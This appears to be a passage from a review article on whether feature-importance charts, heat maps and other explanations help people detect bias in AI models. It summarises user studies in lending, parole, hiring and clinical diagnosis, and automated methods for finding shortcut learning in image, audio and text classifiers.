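| Chart against no chart, before disclosure | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| After disclosing bias, no chart | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
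| After disclosing bias and correlation, no chart | – | – | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| After disclosing bias, with chart | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| After disclosing bias and correlation, with chart | – | – | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Chart and bias disclosure against neither | −1.01* | +0.01 | −0.27* | −0.03 |
| Chart and both disclosures against neither | – | – | −0.46* | +0.03 |

With the university model, people who had charts made fairer decisions after a disclosure, especially if it included the correlation. But the disclosure only offset the harm done by the chart, since people with both decided no more fairly than people with neither (last two rows).

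Even this benefit is uncertain, because no group judged a second set of applicants without a disclosure. Practice, or the questions about fairness after the first set, may have contributed to the improvement. Parity can also rise if people accept more women regardless of whether they are likely to repay. After the disclosures, people with charts did approve more applicants who were unlikely to repay. Others still trusted the model, including one who wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

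Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, instead displayed a warning about bias beside each recommendation. They asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Decisions made with the chart showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias than those made alone, but were only marginally fairer than those made with advice alone. The advice was balanced between groups, which may explain much of the improvement. The researchers also generated the bias figures at random, so the study tests how people react to a warning and cannot show whether a chart helps them correct a real bias.

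### Six charts of one biased model

The design of a chart also affects whether people notice direct bias. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, collected 26 visualisations from 20 explanation tools and sorted them on 27 design dimensions. Each dimension was a yes-or-no question, such as whether colour shows the direction of a feature's effect, or whether the chart states the size of the effect or leaves the reader to infer it. The researchers then tested six of the charts, which covered most of these design features:

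- **LIME** draws bars to the left or right for each feature, beside a table of the applicant's details and the probability of each outcome.
- **SHAP waterfall** charts use a series of bars to lead from a starting value to the final prediction.
- **SHAP force** plots put the same contributions into a single horizontal bar.
- **ELI5** lists the contributions in a coloured table.
- **Ceteris-Paribus** charts have a separate graph for each feature, showing how the prediction would change if only that feature changed.
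- **Anchors** gives a rule in words, stating conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction.

All six explained the same loan recommendations. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and on test data it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Participants saw seven scenarios, one of which compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different decisions. After each scenario, participants answered questions about how the model had reached its decision, whether it was discriminatory and how much they trusted it.

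The whole project had 818 participants, about three quarters of whom had no knowledge of machine learning or were beginners. The 438 who saw these six charts had the following average scores:

| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
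| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People understood the model much better when the chart showed each feature's contribution than when they had to infer it from Ceteris-Paribus charts or Anchors. With the contributions shown, they also perceived more bias and trusted the model less. The comparison slightly disadvantages Ceteris-Paribus charts, because the questions were about which features mattered most and these charts are not meant to rank features.

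Across individuals, better comprehension also went with lower trust, with a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias seems to explain the link. Each additional point of comprehension went with 0.27 points more perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 points less trust:

0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63

Kaufman and colleagues found no significant link between comprehension and trust after controlling for perceived bias. People who understood the model seem to have distrusted it because they saw that it was biased, which is the effect a useful chart should have.

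### Changing the chart or the model

These links are correlations, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments in which they changed one thing at a time. They report the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Researchers usually consider 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
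|---|---|---|---|
| Add explicit values to a Ceteris-Paribus chart | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Keep the biased model but make its bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first experiment supports printing the size and direction of each contribution. In the second, the researchers trained a new model to approve women and men, and younger and older people, at similar rates. Its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 81.4% for the original. People rightly saw less bias in it and trusted it more.

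The third experiment is more worrying because people who saw a more complicated chart perceived less bias and trusted the model more, even though both groups saw the same biased model make the same decisions. For one group, the researchers added Ceteris-Paribus graphs that appeared when people moved the mouse over a feature. For the other, they simplified the chart by removing its axes. The paper gives the effect on trust as 0.20 in its results and 0.19 in its introduction.

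The model had not improved, so the extra trust came entirely from how the chart presented it. This presentation raised trust nearly half as much as making the model fairer did. Comprehension was almost the same in both groups, so a developer who tested only comprehension would miss the problem. A company could, intentionally or not, hide bias behind a chart that contains no false information. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) also concerns correct but irrelevant detail that builds trust in a discriminatory model.

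No group saw an unaltered chart, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra graphs hid the bias or the simpler chart made it more obvious. The effects are also small compared with the effect of participants' own expectations. Participants who thought the model would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one, trusted it far more (1.26) and saw much less bias (−0.98).

A few people considered even the fairer model discriminatory because they saw sex and age among its inputs. All 19 non-binary participants in the project judged the model they saw discriminatory, whether it was the biased or the fairer one.

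### Seeing a bias and following it

The studies by Goyal and Kaufman both found that laypeople can notice direct bias when a chart names the protected attribute and shows its effect. Kaufman and colleagues asked people for their opinion of a model and found that better charts reduced trust. Goyal and colleagues recorded what people decided about applicants and found that charts increased agreement with the model. These results don't necessarily conflict, because someone can distrust a model and still follow it, especially a layperson who has little other information when judging a stranger's loan application.

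The tasks also directed people's attention differently. Kaufman's participants answered questions about discrimination after every scenario and saw the matched man and woman. Goyal's participants were predicting repayment and had no such prompt during the first ten applicants. Kaufman and colleagues compared charts only with other charts, so their study does not show how much bias people would have noticed without a chart.

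A chart that reveals a model's bias can lead people to override its biased recommendations. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people whether short biographies described professors or teachers. Two models made identical recommendations with stereotyped errors, but one relied on gendered words and the other on job-related words. People overrode more of the stereotyped recommendations when the explanations highlighted gendered words, for instance by deciding that a woman was a professor, and made more stereotyped errors when the explanations highlighted job-related words.

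Neither kind of explanation helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model when they saw gendered words. These overrides were no more accurate, and the decisions became more equal because people made different mistakes.

Goyal's participants may have resisted less because gender was only one of several bars on their charts. One participant cited the number of negative bars "aside from gender" to support a prediction that a woman would repay late. The other features on a chart can make a biased prediction seem justified, even when the chart also shows a suspect feature such as gender.

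Kaufman's advice to state contributions explicitly may therefore not apply to proxies. The biased model in that study used sex directly, so a clearer chart made the bias easier to see. If a model used part-time work as a proxy for sex, the same chart might show a prominent zero beside "sex" and reassure people. Neither study tested this, but Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, found that about 10% of law students trusted a biased bail model when they saw that it used race and gender, compared with 70% to 88% of those who saw explanations of the same model that left these features out.

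## How explanations raise trust in biased models

Overreliance means following a model's output when it is wrong. Laypeople who used feature-importance charts to judge loan applicants moved closer to a biased model's predictions, but they knew little about lending. Experiments have mostly found that explanations help data scientists and clinicians less than expected, even though data scientists know how models go wrong and clinicians know what disease looks like.

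### Data scientists and planted errors

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model with an explanation tool. The model used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had first interviewed six data scientists about problems they often faced at work, then built six of these problems into the task.

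Five participants used SHAP charts. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which scores each feature separately and adds up the scores. Because each score depends on only one feature, the tool can draw it as a curve, such as one showing how the score changes with age.

| Problem | What participants were given | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
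| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate types of work | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded twice, in words and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Change over time | A question about whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | A request to suggest improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

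Participants found about 2.5 of the six problems on average, and even that overstates how well they did. The questions almost gave away the last two. The first four were hidden in the data, and participants found them in only 11 of 44 opportunities. The scoring was also generous, because any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests counted as finding the problem.

Of the six flaws, the missing ages most closely resemble the dataset bias discussed so far. Only high earners had their ages replaced with 38, so the data contained too many well-paid 38-year-olds. The model learned this spurious pattern, and its predictions jumped at age 38. The explanation showed the jump as a spike on the age chart, but most participants did not treat it as a warning.

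One participant looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another, who gave the highest possible confidence ratings, compared averages in the dataset, found that they agreed with SHAP and concluded, "All's good!" The averages came from the same false ages, so they contained the same error. The group as a whole rated its understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

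Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and free for anyone to use. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". But two others made little use of the tools because the charts explained less than they had expected.

### How practitioners read the charts

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the normal charts. The rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so the least important features appeared most important.

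The scrambled charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, especially those using the GAM. But people were just as confident in the explanations, just as willing to deploy the model and no more likely to mention suspicions. Across all the groups, 18.3% gave the model a low rating for deployment and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds considered it more ready than not.

Few respondents could say what the charts measured. On charts of a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described the axis that showed the score, compared with 1.9% on charts of a single feature and 1.9% on charts of overall importance. About half did not understand the axis at all, and many of them mistook the score for the model's prediction or for the label in the data. This is a strict test, since someone can rank the bars without being able to define their units. But a person who confuses the model's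 output with the facts in the data will struggle to notice when the two differ.

Two respondents who saw the same normal SHAP charts disagreed about the most important features. One thought they were reasonable and that the model did not "seem to be very much impacted by ethnicity or gender bias". The other was troubled that marital status ranked first and asked whether a lender should approve married people and reject single ones. The first respondent relied on the low ranking of race and sex, which is weak evidence that a model is unbiased because a proxy feature can carry the same information. Some respondents also expected the tools to check for social biases automatically, which no such tool could do.

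People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The researchers had not planned to test these correlations, and there were exceptions. A respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while one with four years' experience looked at scrambled charts and did not see "any red flags".

### Ready-made charts and hasty answers

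Everyone in the 2020 study had an explanation tool, so the study could not show whether people would have done better without one. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added that comparison in an experiment with 119 practitioners. They reused the census data and two of the errors, the false ages and the duplicated education feature.

One group got a model with no built-in explanations and had to write their own code, with some hints, for any charts they wanted. Two groups got ready-made GAM or SHAP charts. The last two got interactive tools that let them edit a person's record and see how the prediction changed.

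People with ready-made charts spent a fifth as long on the task as those without, and their answers about the data and the model were 17% less accurate. People who used the interactive tools also gave inaccurate answers, although the researchers had expected these tools to encourage more careful thought. They also reported more mental effort and rated the tools as harder to use.

The researchers attribute these results to bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions with limited time, information and attention. One consequence is satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. They illustrate satisficing with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Suppose it predicts that a 37-year-old in first class survived, and someone has to choose a change that would reverse the prediction. Raising the passenger's age to 70 seems right, because older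 passengers were less likely to survive. But the model would still predict survival because the passenger was in first class. Someone who was satisficing would choose the age without considering other changes.

The spike at 38 may have tempted people in the same way. One respondent in the 2020 survey approved of the age chart because it gave "a bonus to individuals in working age range". That could plausibly explain higher scores throughout middle age, but not a jump at a single age.

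However, the experiment does not show that the content of the charts misled people. The group without ready-made charts had the hardest task by design and spent some of their extra time writing code, which may have made them look more closely at the data. Their code could also produce explanations. The fairest conclusion is that people who built their own analysis understood the data better than people who received a finished one. Participants who answered accurately also tended to be more sceptical and less confident. Unlike in the 2020 survey, experience with machine learning did not seem to protect people from hasty judgements.

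### Accurate but irrelevant detail

An explanation can also raise trust by adding information unrelated to how the model works. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* tested an extreme case. The researchers took the records of 20,000 candidates for the US bar exam, which people must pass to practise law, and built a model that predicted every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

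Because most candidates passed, the model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time. The two rules differ only in their predictions for Black men, so the model's lower accuracy means that more of these men passed than failed.

The researchers asked 83 laypeople to predict whether eight candidates would pass, and divided them into three groups:

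- 28 people saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model.
- 27 people also saw figures for the model's accuracy.
- 28 people saw all of this, along with charts of the candidate's characteristics and profiles of similar candidates.

The additional information was accurate but did not help people judge whether the model was fair. Most of it was about features such as grades, which the model did not use.

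People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups combined. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. Their average trust score for it was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information.

In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other two groups. Only three of the 83 participants, one from each group, partly identified what the model relied on, and nobody identified it fully.

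The evidence about perceived fairness is weaker than the evidence about agreement. People with the least information rated the model's racial fairness 3.9 out of 7, while both other groups rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. Even the people with the least information followed most of the model's errors, so the additional information made an existing problem worse.

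No group saw an explanation showing that race and gender were the model's only inputs. Such an explanation might have exposed the problem, since the comparison of six loan charts found that people notice direct discrimination more readily when a chart states each feature's contribution. The experiment also shows that it is dangerous to judge an explanation by how much people like it, because participants who saw everything were the most satisfied, scoring 34.2 compared with 26.4 in the other groups. Developers can also deliberately manipulate explanations to make a biased model look fair.

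### Clinicians and biased diagnoses

Clinicians know which parts of an X-ray matter. The 200 people who looked for planted tags, stripes and blurs did not need this knowledge. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians resist a biased model. Its 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states.

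The clinicians read about nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each one, they saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without help, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. For six others, they also saw a model's predictions, which came from a standard model for three patients and a deliberately biased one for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions.

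One of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Pneumonia affects the lungs, so a map that marked the bones should have looked wrong. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the problem to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice it.

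The changes from baseline accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy to about 62%, a drop nearly four times as large as the gain from the standard model. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning they more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

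With heat maps, clinicians recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, only about a fifth, even though the researchers had tried to make the bias conspicuous. The gain was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), but the top of that range is almost two thirds of the loss, so the study does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. Accuracy was also 1.5 points higher with heat maps when the model was sound, so there is little sign that they were especially useful for exposing bias.

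Lack of background knowledge may be part of the reason. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of the participants did not know AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Someone who doesn't know this might see a highlighted spine as a technical quirk, when it is a sign that the model is responding to age. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, mixed in with sound ones, so they had little chance to notice a pattern across patients.

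The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and took part through an online survey without a real patient. Radiologists, who read X-rays routinely, might do better. The result still matters for regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This safeguard works only if clinicians can recognise faulty logic.

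### Trust and safety in medical imaging

Other research on medical images has seldom tested this ability. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which a total of 861 clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 reported an increase. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting incorrect predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

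In one of the two studies that found harm, clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases that researchers had chosen because the model misclassified them. The other found that more detailed explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy. The study with mixed results found that explanations made clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions. The two studies that found a benefit both used explanations designed to prevent overreliance, for example by presenting arguments for contrasting diagnoses.

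Reported gains in accuracy also need careful interpretation, because they may come from the model's predictions rather than its explanations. In one study that the review describes, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad heat maps raised accuracy to 88.5%, not a significant further improvement. In an emergency department, 45 doctors who used a model during real work did not change their diagnoses in response to its predictions and heat maps.

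About two thirds of these studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues judge most of the studies to be at high risk of bias in their methods. The studies also concern incorrect predictions in general, whereas a model with dataset bias makes the same kind of error for the same kind of patient. Such errors could be easier to spot over time or harder to spot in a single case.

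Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it affects their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation of which features mattered did not increase that influence. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations were unrelated to whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions. A hospital that surveyed its staff about an explanation tool could therefore learn very little about whether they rely too much on the AI.

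### Biased hiring advice with plausible reasons

People can follow biased advice repeatedly without noticing the pattern. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked laypeople to act as hiring managers and make 60 choices, each between two candidates. Participants made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with advice from a supposed AI assistant and the last 20 alone. They saw each candidate's photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills.

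In each set of 20 pairs, 14 consisted of a man and a woman. For these pairs, the assistant always recommended the man to two of the four groups of participants and always recommended the woman to the other two. One group of each kind also received counterfactual explanations that the assistant would have recommended the other candidate if a particular score, such as education, had been higher.

Only 8 of the 294 participants in the analysis reported noticing any systematic bias. This is probably an undercount, because the researchers only asked an optional, open question about whether people had noticed anything about the tool. But 51 participants tried to work out how the assistant made its choices, and many of their guesses were about qualifications or the candidate's position on the screen.

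When the candidates were about equally qualified, participants followed the advice 70% of the time. If they had ignored it, they would have agreed with it about half the time. Explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how much they trusted the assistant.

The explanations did seem to affect what people did after the assistant stopped advising them. Participants who had received only advice shifted towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had also seen explanations shifted towards the other gender. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people react against the assistant's preferences, perhaps without fully realising it. If so, the explanations replaced one bias with another and did not improve fairness.

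The reversal needs replication before anyone relies on it. It comes from a subset of 130 people who had seen equally qualified candidates both before and after the advice, with only 31 to 37 people in each group. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but nobody had predicted a reversal, and the proposed reason is speculative.

The explanations were also false. The assistant always favoured one gender in mixed pairs, so a higher education score would not have changed its recommendation. An accurate counterfactual would have changed the candidate's gender, which might have made the bias obvious. The study therefore tests how people respond to a plausible excuse for discrimination. Its findings are still relevant to real systems, because explanations that vary only a candidate's qualifications can also draw attention away from gender.

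### Warnings about a model's bias

Daish and colleagues found the opposite in their parole experiment, where 48 laypeople made fairer decisions when they saw a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Unlike the explanations in the hiring study, the chart made it explicit that the model might discriminate. A line marked the size and direction of the overall bias, and bars showed how much each feature contributed to it.

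Participants understood the chart moderately well, correctly identifying the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. But the warning did not significantly reduce their reliance on the AI. They agreed with it in 57% of cases when they saw the chart and 59% when they did not. Their overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in every condition. They also found the system harder to use with the chart, rating its usability 65, compared with 73 for advice alone and 76 for no advice.

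The bias figures were random, the recommendations were balanced between groups, and the improvement over unexplained advice was marginal. The measure of fairness also has a problem. For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole, and did the same for men and women. They then averaged the size of the gap across participants, ignoring its direction.

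This measure shrinks when people make more decisions, even if their fairness doesn't change. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with advice and the chart. Someone who decides 8 cases by flipping a coin might easily deny parole to three of the four Black candidates and two of the four white ones, a gap of 25 percentage points. Over 32 cases, chance gaps tend to be smaller. With m candidates in each group, the average gap for a coin-flipper is:

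gap = (2m)! / (m! × m! × 4^m)

For m = 4, this gives 70/256, or 27.3 percentage points. The table compares such figures with the gaps in participants' decisions.

| Condition | Decisions | Ethnic gap | Sex gap | Gap from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| With advice | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With advice and chart | 32 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

The ethnic gaps are almost exactly what coin flips would produce. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation run before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. But the close match suggests that this difference could account for most or all of the improvement. It would also explain why the sex gap narrowed even though the chart dealt only with ethnicity.

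Another result also appears to favour the chart. The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when people decided alone to 53% with advice and 63% with the chart. However, half of the candidates had reoffended, so people who are right 60% of the time overall should normally be right in more than half of their denials. The 45% figure may be low because each person made only a few denials in eight decisions. Testing whether such warnings work would require giving people in every condition the same number of decisions and using a model whose bias is real.

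## Automated searches for unknown biases

People often miss a bias when they examine a model's predictions one at a time. Automated searches go through hundreds or thousands of examples and give a person a short list of suspects. Most follow some version of the same procedure:

1. Collect explanations, or examples to which the model responds strongly, for a whole class or dataset.
2. Group the ones that are alike.
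3. Describe each group in words, such as "photographs with a tag in the corner".
4. Change the input to test the description, for instance by removing the tag, and see whether the prediction changes.

Slice discovery also groups examples, but it looks for errors. A model that relies on a shortcut may make few errors if the test data contain the same shortcut, so most of these searches look instead at what the model responds to. The first three steps only identify a suspected bias, which the fourth step has to confirm.

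### Clustering attribution maps

In an early example, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses very well in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. A feature attribution method gave each pixel a score, with the scores adding up to the model's output. On some photographs, the heat map of these scores highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner and little of the horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

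Checking heat maps by hand is slow, so Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters them by similarity. For horses, it produced four groups. The maps marked the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the last two, they marked the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. The clustering was automatic, but a person still had to work out what the maps in each group had in common.

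The researchers then cut the tag out of horse photographs, which weakened the classifier's decision, and pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, which changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Cutting out the tag hardly affected a neural network trained for the same task. A spurious signal can therefore be present in the data without a particular model having learned it.

The network had learned a different shortcut, using padding at the borders of an image as a sign of an aeroplane. It needed square images, so the software padded each photograph, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut, and found it only when SpRAy separated the aeroplane maps into distinct clusters. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Finding this shortcut is better evidence for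 the search than finding the horse tags, which the researchers already knew about. But it is a single success, and nobody knew how many other shortcuts the photographs contained.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A shortcut can appear in different places in different images, and averaging the attribution maps may hide it. OSCAR compares a model's attributions with those of a balanced model and a model that predicts a sensitive attribute, and produces one map for the whole dataset. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAR to produce a map for each image and then groups the maps.

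For each image, they take OSCAR's three rankings of the image's regions, remove whatever the balanced model's ranking can predict from the other two, and correlate what is left:

shortcut alignment = corr(tested model's remainder, attribute model's remainder)

A high value points to a shortcut. An algorithm then looks for recurring patterns in the regions that contribute to this correlation.

The researchers planted a bias in each of five datasets by changing the mix of examples. In the chest X-rays, 90% of the patients with fluid around the lungs were women, and 90% of those without it were men. The shortcut maps concentrated on the breast shadow or on lower areas outside the lungs, while the maps of legitimate evidence marked the lungs. In a dataset of faces, the model had to recognise blond hair after training on few blond men. The ten images most typical of one group showed mostly men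 and mostly blond people, and the model was wrong about nine of them. This result makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers displayed the two groups with the highest error rates out of eight.

The researchers tested the maps by hiding an eighth of each image. On the bird photographs, hiding the areas marked as legitimate evidence reduced one network's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for random areas. Hiding the shortcut areas raised accuracy by 1.3 points. These results suggest that the maps of legitimate evidence are useful, but the shortcut maps did less well. If the hidden areas had contained the whole shortcut, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups should have narrowed. With the group maps, it narrowed in only 3 of the 10 combinations of dataset and network. One likely reason is that the background fills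 most of a bird photograph, so much of it remains visible when an eighth of the image is hidden.

Like OSCAR, the method works only for an attribute that someone already suspects, but it can reveal unexpected forms of that bias. Achara and colleagues propose first using slice discovery to suggest which attributes to examine.

### Hiding the part that should matter

An investigator who doesn't know what the shortcut is can hide the part of the image the model should use. If the model still performs well, it must be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tried this with 93,203 chest X-rays in *Mask of Truth*. They trained separate networks on full images, images with the lungs hidden and images showing only the lungs. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient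 without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

With a rectangle covering the lungs, the networks still reached at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the angle of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks were getting extra information from the rest of the image. Networks trained on full images did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays that showed only the lungs.

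Some of this information could be medically relevant, so the researchers also asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 of the images. In the images without lungs, the resident found two of the 35 cases of the conditions. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. This supports the suspicion that the networks used clues with no clinical meaning, although it comes from one reader, who was not told the angle of the X-ray.

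The test does not identify these clues. SHAP explanations sometimes marked a pacemaker when the network predicted an enlarged heart, which a doctor would recognise as a shortcut. In other cases they marked the edges of the image, where the researchers saw no reason for the prediction.

A model can also pass this test while relying on a shortcut. Doctors diagnose glaucoma in photographs of the eye from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. With the disc hidden, networks scored close to chance, as a sound model should. But when researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of a network trained on discs alone rose from 0.78 to 1.0. The network was responding to size, and a large disc is not in itself a sign of glaucoma. SHAP had correctly marked the disc but could not show which property of it mattered. A network trained on full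 photographs may depend less on size, because the edge of a mask makes the disc's size unusually obvious.

### Shortcuts in sound

A short fragment of sound is harder to interpret than a highlighted patch of a photograph. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) uses language models to describe such fragments. The method blanks out parts of a recording to find the moments that most affect the classifier's output, and keeps the top 10%. Six models that can process audio then describe what remains. Another language model takes the descriptions of 30 recordings from each class and extracts recurring concepts. A concept counts only if at least three of the six audio models support it.

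The researchers planted five biases by choosing recordings in which a second sound always accompanied the one the classifier had to recognise. They then tested each classifier on recordings with and without the second sound. Each score below is the average of the rates at which the classifier recognised the target sound and correctly rejected other sounds.

| Target and second sound | Score with second sound | Score without it | Related concept found |
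|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

The dog classifier had not learned its shortcut, since its score did not fall when the clock was absent. The search clearly identified three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned. For the fourth, it found only a "continuous sound", so someone would have to listen to the recordings to recognise the wind. One of the six audio models identified wind, but the agreement rule discarded its answer. The bird shortcut may also be weaker than it looks, because a classifier trained without wind also did better on windy recordings (0.85 compared with 0.76), so those recordings were probably easier in general.

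Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, because the search never returned a planted sound when the classifier had not learned it. But the results would be harder to interpret for someone who did not know what to look for. An applause classifier with no planted bias still produced the concepts "Beep" and "Explosion". The explosion was probably the applause itself, misidentified by the audio models. The beep may have been music cut off abruptly by the method, since half of the 30 applause recordings had music tags. The researchers present this as a sign that the search can find shortcuts nobody planted, but they did not remove the music to test whether the classifier relied on it.

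### Patterns in text

Some searches start with the data and don't require a model to test. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that converts another model's internal numbers into a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. Many entries correspond to a recognisable concept, so people can compare datasets by the concepts they contain. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this technique to describe how collections of text differ and to find concepts that tend to occur together. It cites an earlier case in which an entry active mainly on full stops and other punctuation predicted whether a text was written by a person or an AI. *LatentDiff* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to large image collections and picks out the images that most distinguish one collection from another.

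These comparisons can reveal a suspicious correlation that no one had thought of. But one model may learn a spurious signal that another ignores, as happened with the horse photographs. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) therefore looks for correlations in text and then checks whether a classifier uses them.

The main test uses a classifier that labels pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds that a pair is labeled "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. A language model takes examples without their labels and generates patterns of this kind, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests then keep the patterns that are linked to a label in two separate parts of the data.

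Another language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. Suppose the first sentence is "She left at noon" and the second is "She never left". The second could become "She stayed all day", which still contradicts the first. The effect is the change in the probability that the classifier gives to the suspect label:

Δp = p(after rewriting) − p(before rewriting)

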